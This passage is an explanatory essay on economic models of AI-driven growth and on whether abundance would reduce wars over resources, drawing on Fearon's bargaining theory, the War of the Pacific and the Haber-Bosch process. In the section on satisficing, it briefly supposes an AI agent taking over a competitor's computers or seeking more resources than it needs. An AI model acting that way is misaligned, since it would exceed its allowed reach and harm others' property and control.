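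If AI continues this pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes and incomes become infinite around 2060. For most of the period before then, the tasks that still need people hold growth down. Charles Jones (2026) adds in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links may delay the benefits of AI but bring its dangers sooner, because an attacker needs to break only one link in a chain of tasks that must all work.

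Jones and Tonetti's results are preliminary. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quotes an earlier draft in which output was 4 per cent higher by 2040 and an explosion might become visible some time after 2100. Coey's main objection is that new ideas in the model improve all tasks in the same general way, whereas real companies would have a strong incentive to work on whichever task was holding them back. The model also has no digital workers whose numbers can grow through investment. In Jones and Tonetti's fastest case, growth reaches 13 per cent by 2040. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), expects automation to come sooner and growth to be at least 30 per cent by then.

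Growth in Epoch AI's GATE model depends heavily on how quickly AI takes over tasks. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports growth above 20 per cent a year once AI can do 30 per cent of tasks, and above 30 per cent once it can do 50–70 per cent. GATE also has weak links, with an elasticity of substitution between tasks of about 0.6. But investors in the model put about a quarter of world output into AI from the start, so AI takes over tasks within years instead of decades.

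Potlogea and Ho don't believe the model's near-term figures. It predicts growth of 23 per cent in 2027, which they call extremely unlikely, and its recommended investment in AI is $25 trillion in 2025 alone. They changed the model so that investors were less certain, AI companies kept less of the value they created, and displaced workers couldn't change tasks. With all three changes, growth was still 12 per cent when AI could do 40 per cent of tasks. They conclude that nobody should be very confident that explosive growth will or won't happen. That seems reasonable, although a model whose recommended investment is so far from what any investor has made may also be wrong about other things.

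### AI as a tool or as a worker

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, examines what people would give up by never letting AI replace them. It uses a model to compare a "Tool World", where AI makes researchers more productive but can't work alone, with an "Agent World", where AI can replace both workers and researchers, and companies can make more agents by buying more computing. Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different assumptions.

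By 2045, output in Agent World was on average 3.55 times that in Tool World and 3.68 times that in an economy without AI. Output in Tool World was only 3 per cent higher than in the economy without AI. Elsewhere, the report describes Agent World's output as both "three times" and "nearly four times" that of Tool World.

A few runs with enormous growth raise these averages. Median growth was 4.6 per cent a year in Agent World and 2.0 per cent in Tool World, and at those rates Agent World's economy would be only about 1.7 times the size of Tool World's after 20 years. In about 2 per cent of runs, Tool World did slightly better, usually because computing was scarce and the agents were inefficient. The most important assumption was how many agents a given amount of computing could support, which Sytsma varied a thousandfold because nobody knows the true figure.

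Agent World comes out ahead so often largely because of Sytsma's assumptions. Sytsma assumes that an agent is a perfect substitute for one to ten human workers, so there are no weak links between people and machines, and that safety problems are already solved. Sytsma describes the two worlds as extremes and makes no prediction. To justify staying in Tool World until 2045, greater safety and other benefits outside the model would have to be worth 1.2–2.8 times a year's GDP. Someone who thinks uncontrolled agents could cause a catastrophe might well value those benefits that highly.

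### What economists expect

Most economists expect much less growth than these models allow. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey, which ended in February 2026, of 69 leading economists, along with AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The economists put the chance of very rapid AI progress by 2030 at 14 per cent. In that scenario, AI runs companies as well as a competent chief executive, and robots do nearly all household and factory tasks faster than people. Even then, the median economist expected growth of 3.5 per cent a year, compared with 2.5 per cent in their overall forecast.

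By 2050 the extra growth would make the economy 25 per cent larger. In the weak-link formula, making just over a tenth of tasks free would produce that gain. A gain this small is hard to reconcile with machines that can do most of the work, unless people barely use them or something else goes badly wrong. The economists did mention slow adoption, as well as shortages of power and chips, ageing populations and trade wars, and some thought that many people would stop working. They were also unsure, and their typical range for growth in 2050 was 1 to 7 per cent. They answered before AI systems began solving famous mathematical problems in large numbers, and might now think rapid progress more likely.

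Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the strongest case for slow adoption in *AI as Normal Technology*. They treat inventing a method, building useful products with it and adopting those products as separate steps, and expect adoption to take decades. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system, for example, has to train staff, change its procedures and settle who is responsible for mistakes. Similarly, factories gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until owners redesigned their buildings and work around small motors at each machine.

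Electrification took about 40 years to spread and computers about 20, according to AI Frontiers. AI could spread faster because it runs on equipment people already have and can help with the paperwork of adopting it. Korinek and colleagues report that 18 per cent of American firms, employing 32 per cent of workers, used AI in late 2025. Because a firm may use AI for only a few tasks, they assume that by mid-2026 people used it only a tenth of the time for the tasks it could affect.

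### Much more code, slightly more software

Programming is a good place to look for weak links because programmers took up AI early. In 2026 the researchers Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads, according to the business school MIT Sloan.

Both figures could be right, because writing code is only part of the work on a release. Suppose it takes 36 per cent of the time, and the rest goes into deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and dealing with customers. If AI makes people 2.8 times as fast at writing code and no faster at anything else, each release takes 77 per cent of the former time, which allows 30 per cent more releases. Even instant coding would allow only 56 per cent more. AI could get past this limit by taking over the testing and reviewing, but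 users would still have limited time to try new programs.

National statistics show no acceleration in productivity so far. Total factor productivity in American business grew by 1.2 per cent a year on average between 1950 and 2023, according to Jones and Tonetti, and Sytsma put the American rate at about 0.9 per cent in 2025. But even the extreme Anthropic scenario implies a total gain of only about 0.4 per cent by mid-2026, which over two years is too small to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. The three Anthropic scenarios barely diverge before 2027, so current data can't rule out any of them.

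### Better decisions are mostly missing

Nearly all of these models treat AI as cheaper labour. Sytsma counts each agent as a number of human workers, and Korinek and colleagues measure how much AI lowers the cost of a task. Neither model includes firms choosing better products or dropping ones that nobody wants. In the Indian textile mills, by contrast, productivity rose by 17 per cent because managers made better use of the workers and looms they had.

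Jones and Tonetti's model has a term for such gains, an overall level of productivity that multiplies the combined output of all tasks. It includes changes in how well an economy allocates its workers and machines. A 17 per cent rise in this term raises output by 17 per cent, however strong the weak-link effect is. But in their simulations of the future, new ideas make machines and people more productive at particular tasks, so AI doesn't improve overall allocation.

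The omission could make the forecasts too low. In Charles Jones's example of a remaining weak link, computers can invert a matrix, a standard calculation, extremely fast, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. If AI became better than people at such choices, it would strengthen the links that slow growth in his models. Nobody has shown that it can do this across a whole economy, and the AI shopkeepers' results suggest that long series of varied decisions are still difficult for AI.

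However, better allocation by itself speeds up growth only temporarily. If it raised Indian manufacturing output by 40 per cent, the low end of Hsieh and Klenow's estimate, and the gain was spread over 20 years, output would grow about 1.7 percentage points a year faster during that period.

GDP also leaves out much of the benefit of good decisions, so even a model that predicted GDP perfectly would underestimate their value. For example, when a storm warning saves a warehouse full of stock, the owner is better off, but GDP may be lower because nobody has to manufacture replacements.

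### Scenarios and early signs

AI Frontiers suggests watching wages, adoption in regulated industries and the productivity of research. The table adds signs that follow from the other models.

| Scenario | What it assumes | Result | Early signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little change (Acemoglu; modest scenario of Korinek and colleagues) | AI helps with few tasks, or people seldom use it | Productivity about 0.7% higher in total | Copywriters' pay falls while nurses' and teachers' pay holds up |
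| Slow adoption (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Organisations take decades to change how they work | Large gains, but spread over decades | Use of AI levels off in hospitals and other regulated workplaces |
| Weak links, historical pace (Jones and Tonetti) | Elasticity of 0.3; automation continues as before | Growth of 2.5% a year by 2075 | Much more code, few more useful programs |
| Rapid automation of mental work (extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues) | AI does 30% of workers' tasks by 2030 | Growth of 15% a year by 2030 | Office unemployment rises quickly; workers' share of income falls by several points |
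| Self-reinforcing research (Davidson and colleagues) | Few bottlenecks, or very fast automation of new tasks | Explosive growth, possibly within six years | Discoveries in many fields increase with spending on computing, even where the number of researchers stays the same |
| Machines that build machines (Trammell and Korinek) | AI and robots can do all production | Growth of 20% a year or more | Robots build factories and data centres with very few people |

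## Whether abundance would end competition for resources: nitrates, bargaining and status

Explosive growth would make most goods plentiful, so one might expect states to fight over them less. Chemists have already ended one shortage that led to war. Crops need nitrogen, and in the nineteenth century the richest supplies that farmers could use were on the desert coast of South America.

### Guano, nitrates and ammonia

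Seabird droppings, called guano, lay tens of metres deep on Peru's Chincha Islands. European farmers began buying guano as fertiliser in the 1840s, and by the 1860s it provided more than half of the Peruvian government's revenue. In 1864 a Spanish squadron seized the islands during a quarrel over debts and over an attack on Spanish immigrants. Peru and Chile then fought Spain together in the Chincha Islands War, and the Spanish fleet shelled the Chilean port of Valparaíso in 1866 before going home.

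Peru and Chile later fought each other in the War of the Pacific (1879–84). The Atacama Desert, where their territories met Bolivia's, contained sodium nitrate, which farmers used as fertiliser and arms makers for explosives. *A Dynamic Theory of Resource Wars* (Acemoglu, Golosov and colleagues, 2011) cites research that found no other deposits worth mining before the First World War. Chile and Bolivia had agreed in 1866 to share the income from guano in a disputed area equally, and in 1874 Bolivia promised not to raise taxes on Chilean companies there for 25 years. Four years later it taxed nitrate exports. When a Chilean company refused to pay, Bolivia prepared to auction the company's property, and Chilean troops landed on the day of the auction. Chile defeated Bolivia and its ally Peru, took nitrate fields from both, and left Bolivia without a coast. Nitrate then provided almost half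 of the Chilean government's revenue until the First World War.

In 1898 the British chemist William Crookes warned that the world would run short of wheat within decades unless chemists learned to make fertiliser from the air, which is mostly nitrogen. Fritz Haber showed how in 1909:

N₂ + 3H₂ → 2NH₃

Factories can turn the product, ammonia, into fertiliser or explosives. The reaction needs heat, very high pressure and a catalyst, a substance that speeds up a reaction without being consumed. At the German company BASF, Carl Bosch developed equipment that could withstand the pressure, and a team of chemists ran thousands of experiments to find a cheap catalyst. The first factory opened in 1913.

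Chile's share of the world's nitrogen supply fell from more than half before the First World War to roughly a tenth in the 1930s. The Great Depression made the collapse worse. Tens of thousands of miners lost their jobs, and some of the Atacama's mining towns are still empty. The rest of the world gained far more than Chile lost. The world's population has grown from under 2 billion in 1913 to more than 8 billion, and synthetic fertiliser now helps feed about half of it. But cheap ammonia also removed a limit on war. The British navy cut Germany off from Chilean nitrate in 1914, and without its ammonia factories Germany would probably have run short of explosives much sooner.

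States no longer go to war over nitrate, but they now depend on one another for other resources. Most ammonia factories get their hydrogen from natural gas, which many countries have to import. Crops also need phosphate, and Morocco controls most of the known reserves, some of them in the disputed territory of Western Sahara. The land Chile conquered turned out to hold some of the world's largest deposits of copper and lithium. Bolivia still wants access to the sea, but it lost the case it brought against Chile in 2013 at the International Court of Justice.

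### Why states could share instead of fighting

War destroys lives and property, so both sides could do better by agreeing in advance on the division they expect it to produce. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) uses a simple model to ask why they don't.

Suppose two states want a territory worth 100. The stronger one has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, the winner takes everything, and fighting costs each side 10. On average, the stronger state gets 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 from a war and the weaker one gets 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30. Any division that gives the stronger state between 50 and 70 is therefore at least as good for both as fighting. Fearon calls this the bargaining range, and its width equals the two sides' combined costs of fighting.

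If technology cut the territory's value to 10 and war still cost as much, the stronger state would lose 4 on average by fighting and the weaker one would lose 6. Each state would rather give up the whole territory than fight over it. Nitrate fields lost much of their value to technology after 1913.

AI could also lower the costs of war. If robots did the fighting and each side's costs fell to 1, the stronger state would again gain from war, by 5 on average, and would insist on at least half of the territory. Abundance makes conquest less attractive only if the value of the territory falls faster than the costs of war.

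### Bluffing and shifts in power

One reason states miss a peaceful bargain is that each knows things the other doesn't. If p and r are the two sides' own estimates of their chances of winning, and V is the value of the territory, an acceptable division exists only when

(p + r − 1) × V ≤ the two sides' combined costs

If the territory is worth 100 and both states think they have an 80 per cent chance of winning, their expected gains before costs add up to 160, which is 60 more than the territory is worth. The combined costs of war are only 20, so no division would satisfy both. If the territory is worth only 10, overconfidence can't cause a war at these costs, because the expected gains can exceed the territory's value by at most 10.

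States could in principle correct their estimates of their chances in a war by sharing information, but they often have good reason not to. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan could not explain its plan to the Russians without spoiling it.

States also exaggerate how willing they are to fight. Suppose the stronger state thinks war is equally likely to cost the weaker one 10 or 35. The weaker state would accept a demand for slightly less than 70 in either case. It would accept a demand for 94 if its cost were 35, but would fight if its cost were 10, and war is worth 50 to the stronger state. Demanding 94 therefore gives the stronger state (94 + 50) / 2 = 72 on average, so it does slightly better by accepting an even chance of war. The weaker state can't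 prevent this by announcing that its costs are low, since it would make the same announcement if they were high.

A second reason is that states can't always trust each other to keep a bargain, especially when power is shifting. Suppose a territory yields 100 this year and 100 next year, and a declining state has an 80 per cent chance of winning a war for it this year but only a 20 per cent chance next year. If it attacks now, it can expect 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150, where the 10 is its losses from fighting. If it waits, its rival can offer it at most 100 this year and will have to leave it only 10 next year, because that is all it could then expect from a war (0.2 × 100 − 10). Waiting brings at most 110, so the declining state attacks. Both states would do better if the rival promised 60 next year and kept its promise, but once it was stronger it would have no reason to keep it. Bolivia's tax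 promise failed in a similar way, because no authority could hold a later Bolivian government to it.

Powell (2006) finds that large, rapid shifts in power can explain several kinds of war, including wars over places such as the Golan Heights, which make whoever holds them stronger in later disputes. Cheap goods would help in the two-year example, since a state fighting over 10 a year would do better to wait. They would help much less if the winner gained lasting power over the loser. Europe was richer in 1914 than it had ever been, but Fearon notes that German leaders were willing to risk war partly because they feared that Russia's power would keep growing.

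### When plenty makes a resource more valuable

Technology that makes a resource more plentiful lowers its price but can raise the total value of the supply. The effect on total value depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how much more people buy when the price falls.

| Elasticity of demand | Price after supply doubles | Total value of the supply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% of the old price | Half as much |
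| 1 | 50% | Unchanged |
| 2 | 71% | 1.4 times as much |

In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, a country that buys a resource can arm itself and invade the country that owns it. As the resource runs out, the incentive to invade grows if the price elasticity of demand is below one and shrinks if it is above one. Estimates for oil are between 0.01 and 0.1 in the short run and below one in the long run. Demand for nitrate was also inelastic, since British farmers kept buying it when the price rose. Technology that makes such necessities plentiful should therefore reduce the incentive to seize them.

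Private owners can make war more likely without meaning to. As competing companies extract the resource, the rest becomes more tempting to an invader, but no single company has a reason to slow down. If they expect an invasion, they extract even faster, which makes it come sooner. A government that limits extraction can keep the peace in some cases. In others, its control makes war more likely, because the country buying the resource has to stay armed to get good terms and may decide that conquest is cheaper than buying.

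Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate the model with the War of the Pacific and with ancient wars over Lebanon's cedars. They chose cases that fit the model, so the cases don't test how often scarcity leads to war.

### Land, status and energy

No technology can give everyone the best view on a beach. In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch called such things positional goods, because their value to the owner depends on what other people have. A spectator at a parade can see better by standing on tiptoe, but if everyone does, they are all less comfortable and nobody sees better.

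Making everyone richer doesn't change who gets a positional good. If ten families bid for the only house on a beach and all become ten times as rich, the richest family still gets it, at up to ten times the price. Fighting over the house would also put ten times as much wealth at risk, so the bargaining range stays about the same relative to the value of the house. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom imagines a world where technology has solved nearly every practical problem and observes, as Keynes did in 1930, that people might go on competing because they want more than others have.

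Most contests for status are peaceful, and people can create more of them. A town with a chess club, a choir and a football team gives people several ways to be the best at something. Rivalry between states is more dangerous when only one side can have what both want. For example, a dispute over which prince should become king of Spain led to the Franco-Prussian War. Fearon doubts that such disputes often cause war by themselves, because states can usually compensate the loser with money or concessions on other issues. Drawing lots is another option, and he notes that Mafia families have used lotteries to share out construction contracts.

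Energy could become much more plentiful, but the supply is finite. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, people produce energy equivalent to about 0.01 per cent of the sunlight that reaches Earth, and could produce a hundred times as much with solar power from less than 2 per cent of the oceans or deserts. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's output. But if energy use grew by 30 per cent a year, people would need all the sunlight that reaches Earth after about 35 years and the Sun's entire output after about 117. The planets and asteroids contain a great deal of metal and rock, but that is also finite.

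### Wants that end and wants that don't

Whether limits like these matter depends on how much people, states and AI systems want. Suppose two powers have 1,000 units of wealth to divide if they cooperate. If they fight, they destroy 100 units and the winner takes the other 900. The stronger power has a 60 per cent chance of winning.

A power with endless wants values every unit of a resource equally. A power whose wants are soon met might value x units at x / (x + 1), so the first unit gives it half the satisfaction it can ever have, and the first 99 units give it 99 per cent.

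| | Least the stronger power would accept | Least the weaker power would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Both have endless wants | 540 | 360 |
| Both have wants that are soon met | about 1.5 | about 0.7 |

When both powers have endless wants, the stronger has to get between 540 and 640 units to keep the peace. When both are easily satisfied, almost any division will keep the peace, so mistakes about strength or resolve are much less dangerous. If only the weaker power is easily satisfied, peace is still easy to keep, but the stronger may end up with nearly everything. An easily satisfied power may still fight if it fears that its rival will later take even the little it needs.

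People can give an AI system an objective with a limit. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* recommends replacing optimisation with satisficing, which means looking for a result that is good enough. An agent told to earn $1 million has less reason to take over a competitor's computers than one told to earn as much as possible. The first agent might still seek more resources than it needs, to be certain of reaching the target.

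### The case that abundance favours cooperation

MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect a century's worth of technological progress to more than double average incomes, and robots could raise them much further. They argue that leaders who understood how large the gains could be might care more about managing the change well than about getting a slightly bigger share. They also cite evidence that as societies get richer, they spend more on safety, are less likely to go to war, and are more likely to become democratic. One explanation is that richer people have more to lose and gain less from further wealth.

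The evidence on income and war doesn't prove that wealth causes peace, because peace also makes countries richer. The evidence also comes from a time when power shifted over decades, while rapid progress in AI could shift it within a few years.

AI might help with the two obstacles Fearon identifies. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI delegates could study both sides' secrets, report only the agreed deal, and forget the rest. Japan and Russia might have settled their dispute in 1904 if they'd had such delegates, though either side might have tried to deceive them. To prevent broken promises, MacAskill and Moorhouse propose building a treaty's terms into automated armies in a way each side can check. But a state could use the same technology to bind itself to a threat, and if two rivals both did so, neither could back down after a mistake.

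### The race for chips and electricity

So far, making AI cheaper has not reduced the competition to produce it. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in 2025 that the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling to a tenth each year, while the number of such models that the world's chips could run was growing about 25-fold. If the lower price were the only reason for that growth, the elasticity of demand would be about 1.4, high enough for more supply to raise the total value. But models were also improving and companies were building for future customers, so the true elasticity may be lower. Jones and Tonetti found that computing's share of American business income had fallen over a longer period, which suggests that demand was inelastic.

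The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and the controls were still in force in late 2026. Data centres also need electricity, and each of the gigawatt campuses that Google and NextEra are developing would use about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. Companies and countries that want more computing therefore compete for power stations, grid connections and sites as well as chips.

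Computing power, like the Golan Heights, can strengthen whoever holds it in later disputes. A country that uses its chips to design better weapons or chips gains an advantage over a rival, even if every household in both countries already has an excellent AI assistant.

### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

An early lead would be especially valuable if it kept growing. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers what would happen if AI and robots could do all work, so that each country could invest its output in more workers. Under ordinary exponential growth, a country that is twice as large as another stays twice as large if both grow at the same rate. But if growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, output follows

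Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. The table uses a k of 0.001, so that the larger economy begins by growing at 10 per cent a year.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| 5 | 200 | 67 | 3 |
| 9 | 1,000 | 91 | 11 |

Trade makes this harder, because the other countries can combine and grow as one large economy. A country would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. The United States has about a quarter, but Forethought thinks it could pass half if it led in AI, much as Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the industrial revolution.

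The more serious obstacle is that countries that are behind can copy the leader. American AI companies would want to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. If their AI taught a German factory to build robots, Germany would have those robots. A government could ban such sales, but it would lose income and need tight control over its own companies. One reader discussing *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* on the forum LessWrong replied that leaks would become rare once AI systems did all the research, because no human employees would know the secrets. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only through a determined, well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying. An alliance that extended today's chip controls might manage this.

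Forethought leaves out how other countries would respond militarily, but Fearon's model suggests that this could be the main danger. A country that expects to become powerless has a reason to attack or sabotage the leader while it still can, even if its own people are getting richer. The leader could reduce that danger by sharing technology or limiting its own military strength. Fearon points out that European powers sometimes let rivals make compensating gains for this purpose. Chip controls may slow a dangerous rival, but they also remove some of the reassurance that sharing technology would provide.

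A country with a temporary lead could make it permanent by claiming resources in space. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this with the expansion of Russia, a modest state that used better weapons to increase its territory 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900. A country that claimed most of the solar system's energy could dominate the others without attacking anyone. They therefore want countries to agree on rules before any of them can reach these resources. Agreement should be easier while nobody knows which country would get there first.

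### Who owns the machines

Abundance may also be shared very unequally within a country. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, revisit the economist Thomas Piketty's argument that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past. A worker has only two hands, so a third hammer adds little, and when the rich bought more machines, returns fell and wages rose. But if machines can run without workers, owners can keep adding them without driving returns down much or raising wages.

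Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. The American coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and over 0.9 for ownership of public companies. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and 42 per cent own no shares. People who own only a modest house would gain little from automation, since they can't use a house to build robots. Trammell and Patel think the coefficient for income could reach 0.95. The highest recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa.

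Even small differences in saving add up at high growth rates. If two families start with equal fortunes, and one fortune grows by 30 per cent a year while the other grows by 20 per cent because its owners spend more, the first family will be 11 times as rich after 30 years. A growing share of wealth would therefore belong to people or institutions with endless wants, which weakens the argument that abundance leads to satisfaction.

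People can become richer even if their share of income shrinks. If output grew a hundredfold while the poorer half's share of income fell from 10 to 1 per cent, the poorer half would have ten times as much as before. They could buy far more food, medicine and entertainment, but would find it harder to outbid the rich for a house by the sea. People with neither a job nor capital would have nothing unless someone gave them an income.

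Poor countries could also lose their main way of catching up. They have grown by bringing in machines and methods that make their workers more productive, and this stops working when the machines no longer need workers.

Trammell and Patel favour a steep tax on capital, which would have to be international because owners can invest elsewhere. Suppose an owner has equal amounts of capital in two countries and invests all new income in the one with the lower tax. At a return of 5 per cent, that country has 10 per cent more of the owner's capital than the other after a year. At 100 per cent, it has three times as much. Countries would therefore face pressure to undercut one another's taxes, even if nearly all their citizens would benefit from a common rate.

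### Planetary limits

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* raises a different objection, that very fast growth could be catastrophic for the environment. The paper draws on post-growth economics, whose supporters want rich countries to aim for wellbeing, fairness and sustainability instead of higher GDP. They argue that production is closely tied to energy and material use, and that extra income adds little to wellbeing once people's needs are met. According to the paper, humanity has already crossed seven of nine planetary boundaries, which are estimates of how much pressure the Earth can safely bear.

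Fertiliser helped push the world over one of these boundaries. Rain washes nitrogen from fields into rivers and seas, where it feeds algae. When the algae die and rot, the water loses its oxygen. After Haber and Bosch removed the limit on how much nitrogen farmers could get, farmers used so much that rivers and seas could not absorb the runoff.

Growth doesn't always increase pollution. Britain has roughly halved its greenhouse gas emissions since 1990 while its economy has grown by about four-fifths, although part of the fall came from moving factories abroad. Emissions per pound of output fell by about 4 per cent a year. At that rate, total emissions would fall if the economy grew by 2 per cent a year, but rise by about 25 per cent a year if it grew by 30 per cent. To keep total emissions level with 30 per cent growth, emissions per pound would have to fall by 23 per cent a year.

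AI might make that possible by finding cleaner methods quickly, and solar power could supply much more energy while emitting little carbon. But even clean energy can cause warming if people use enough of it. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that fusion plants producing half as much power as Earth receives from sunlight would warm the planet by tens of degrees. Beyond some point, industry would have to move into space or stop growing.

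The post-growth answer is to cap total resource use, which prevents the rebound effect. If the law allows an industry 100 tonnes of a metal a year, a design that needs half as much metal lets the industry make twice as many products, but it still uses only 100 tonnes. Someone has to decide how high the cap should be and who gets the permits, which would be scarce by law. A government can settle this within its own borders by selling the permits and sharing out the money. Agreement between countries is harder, because a country that ignored the cap could grow faster and become more powerful than those that kept to it.
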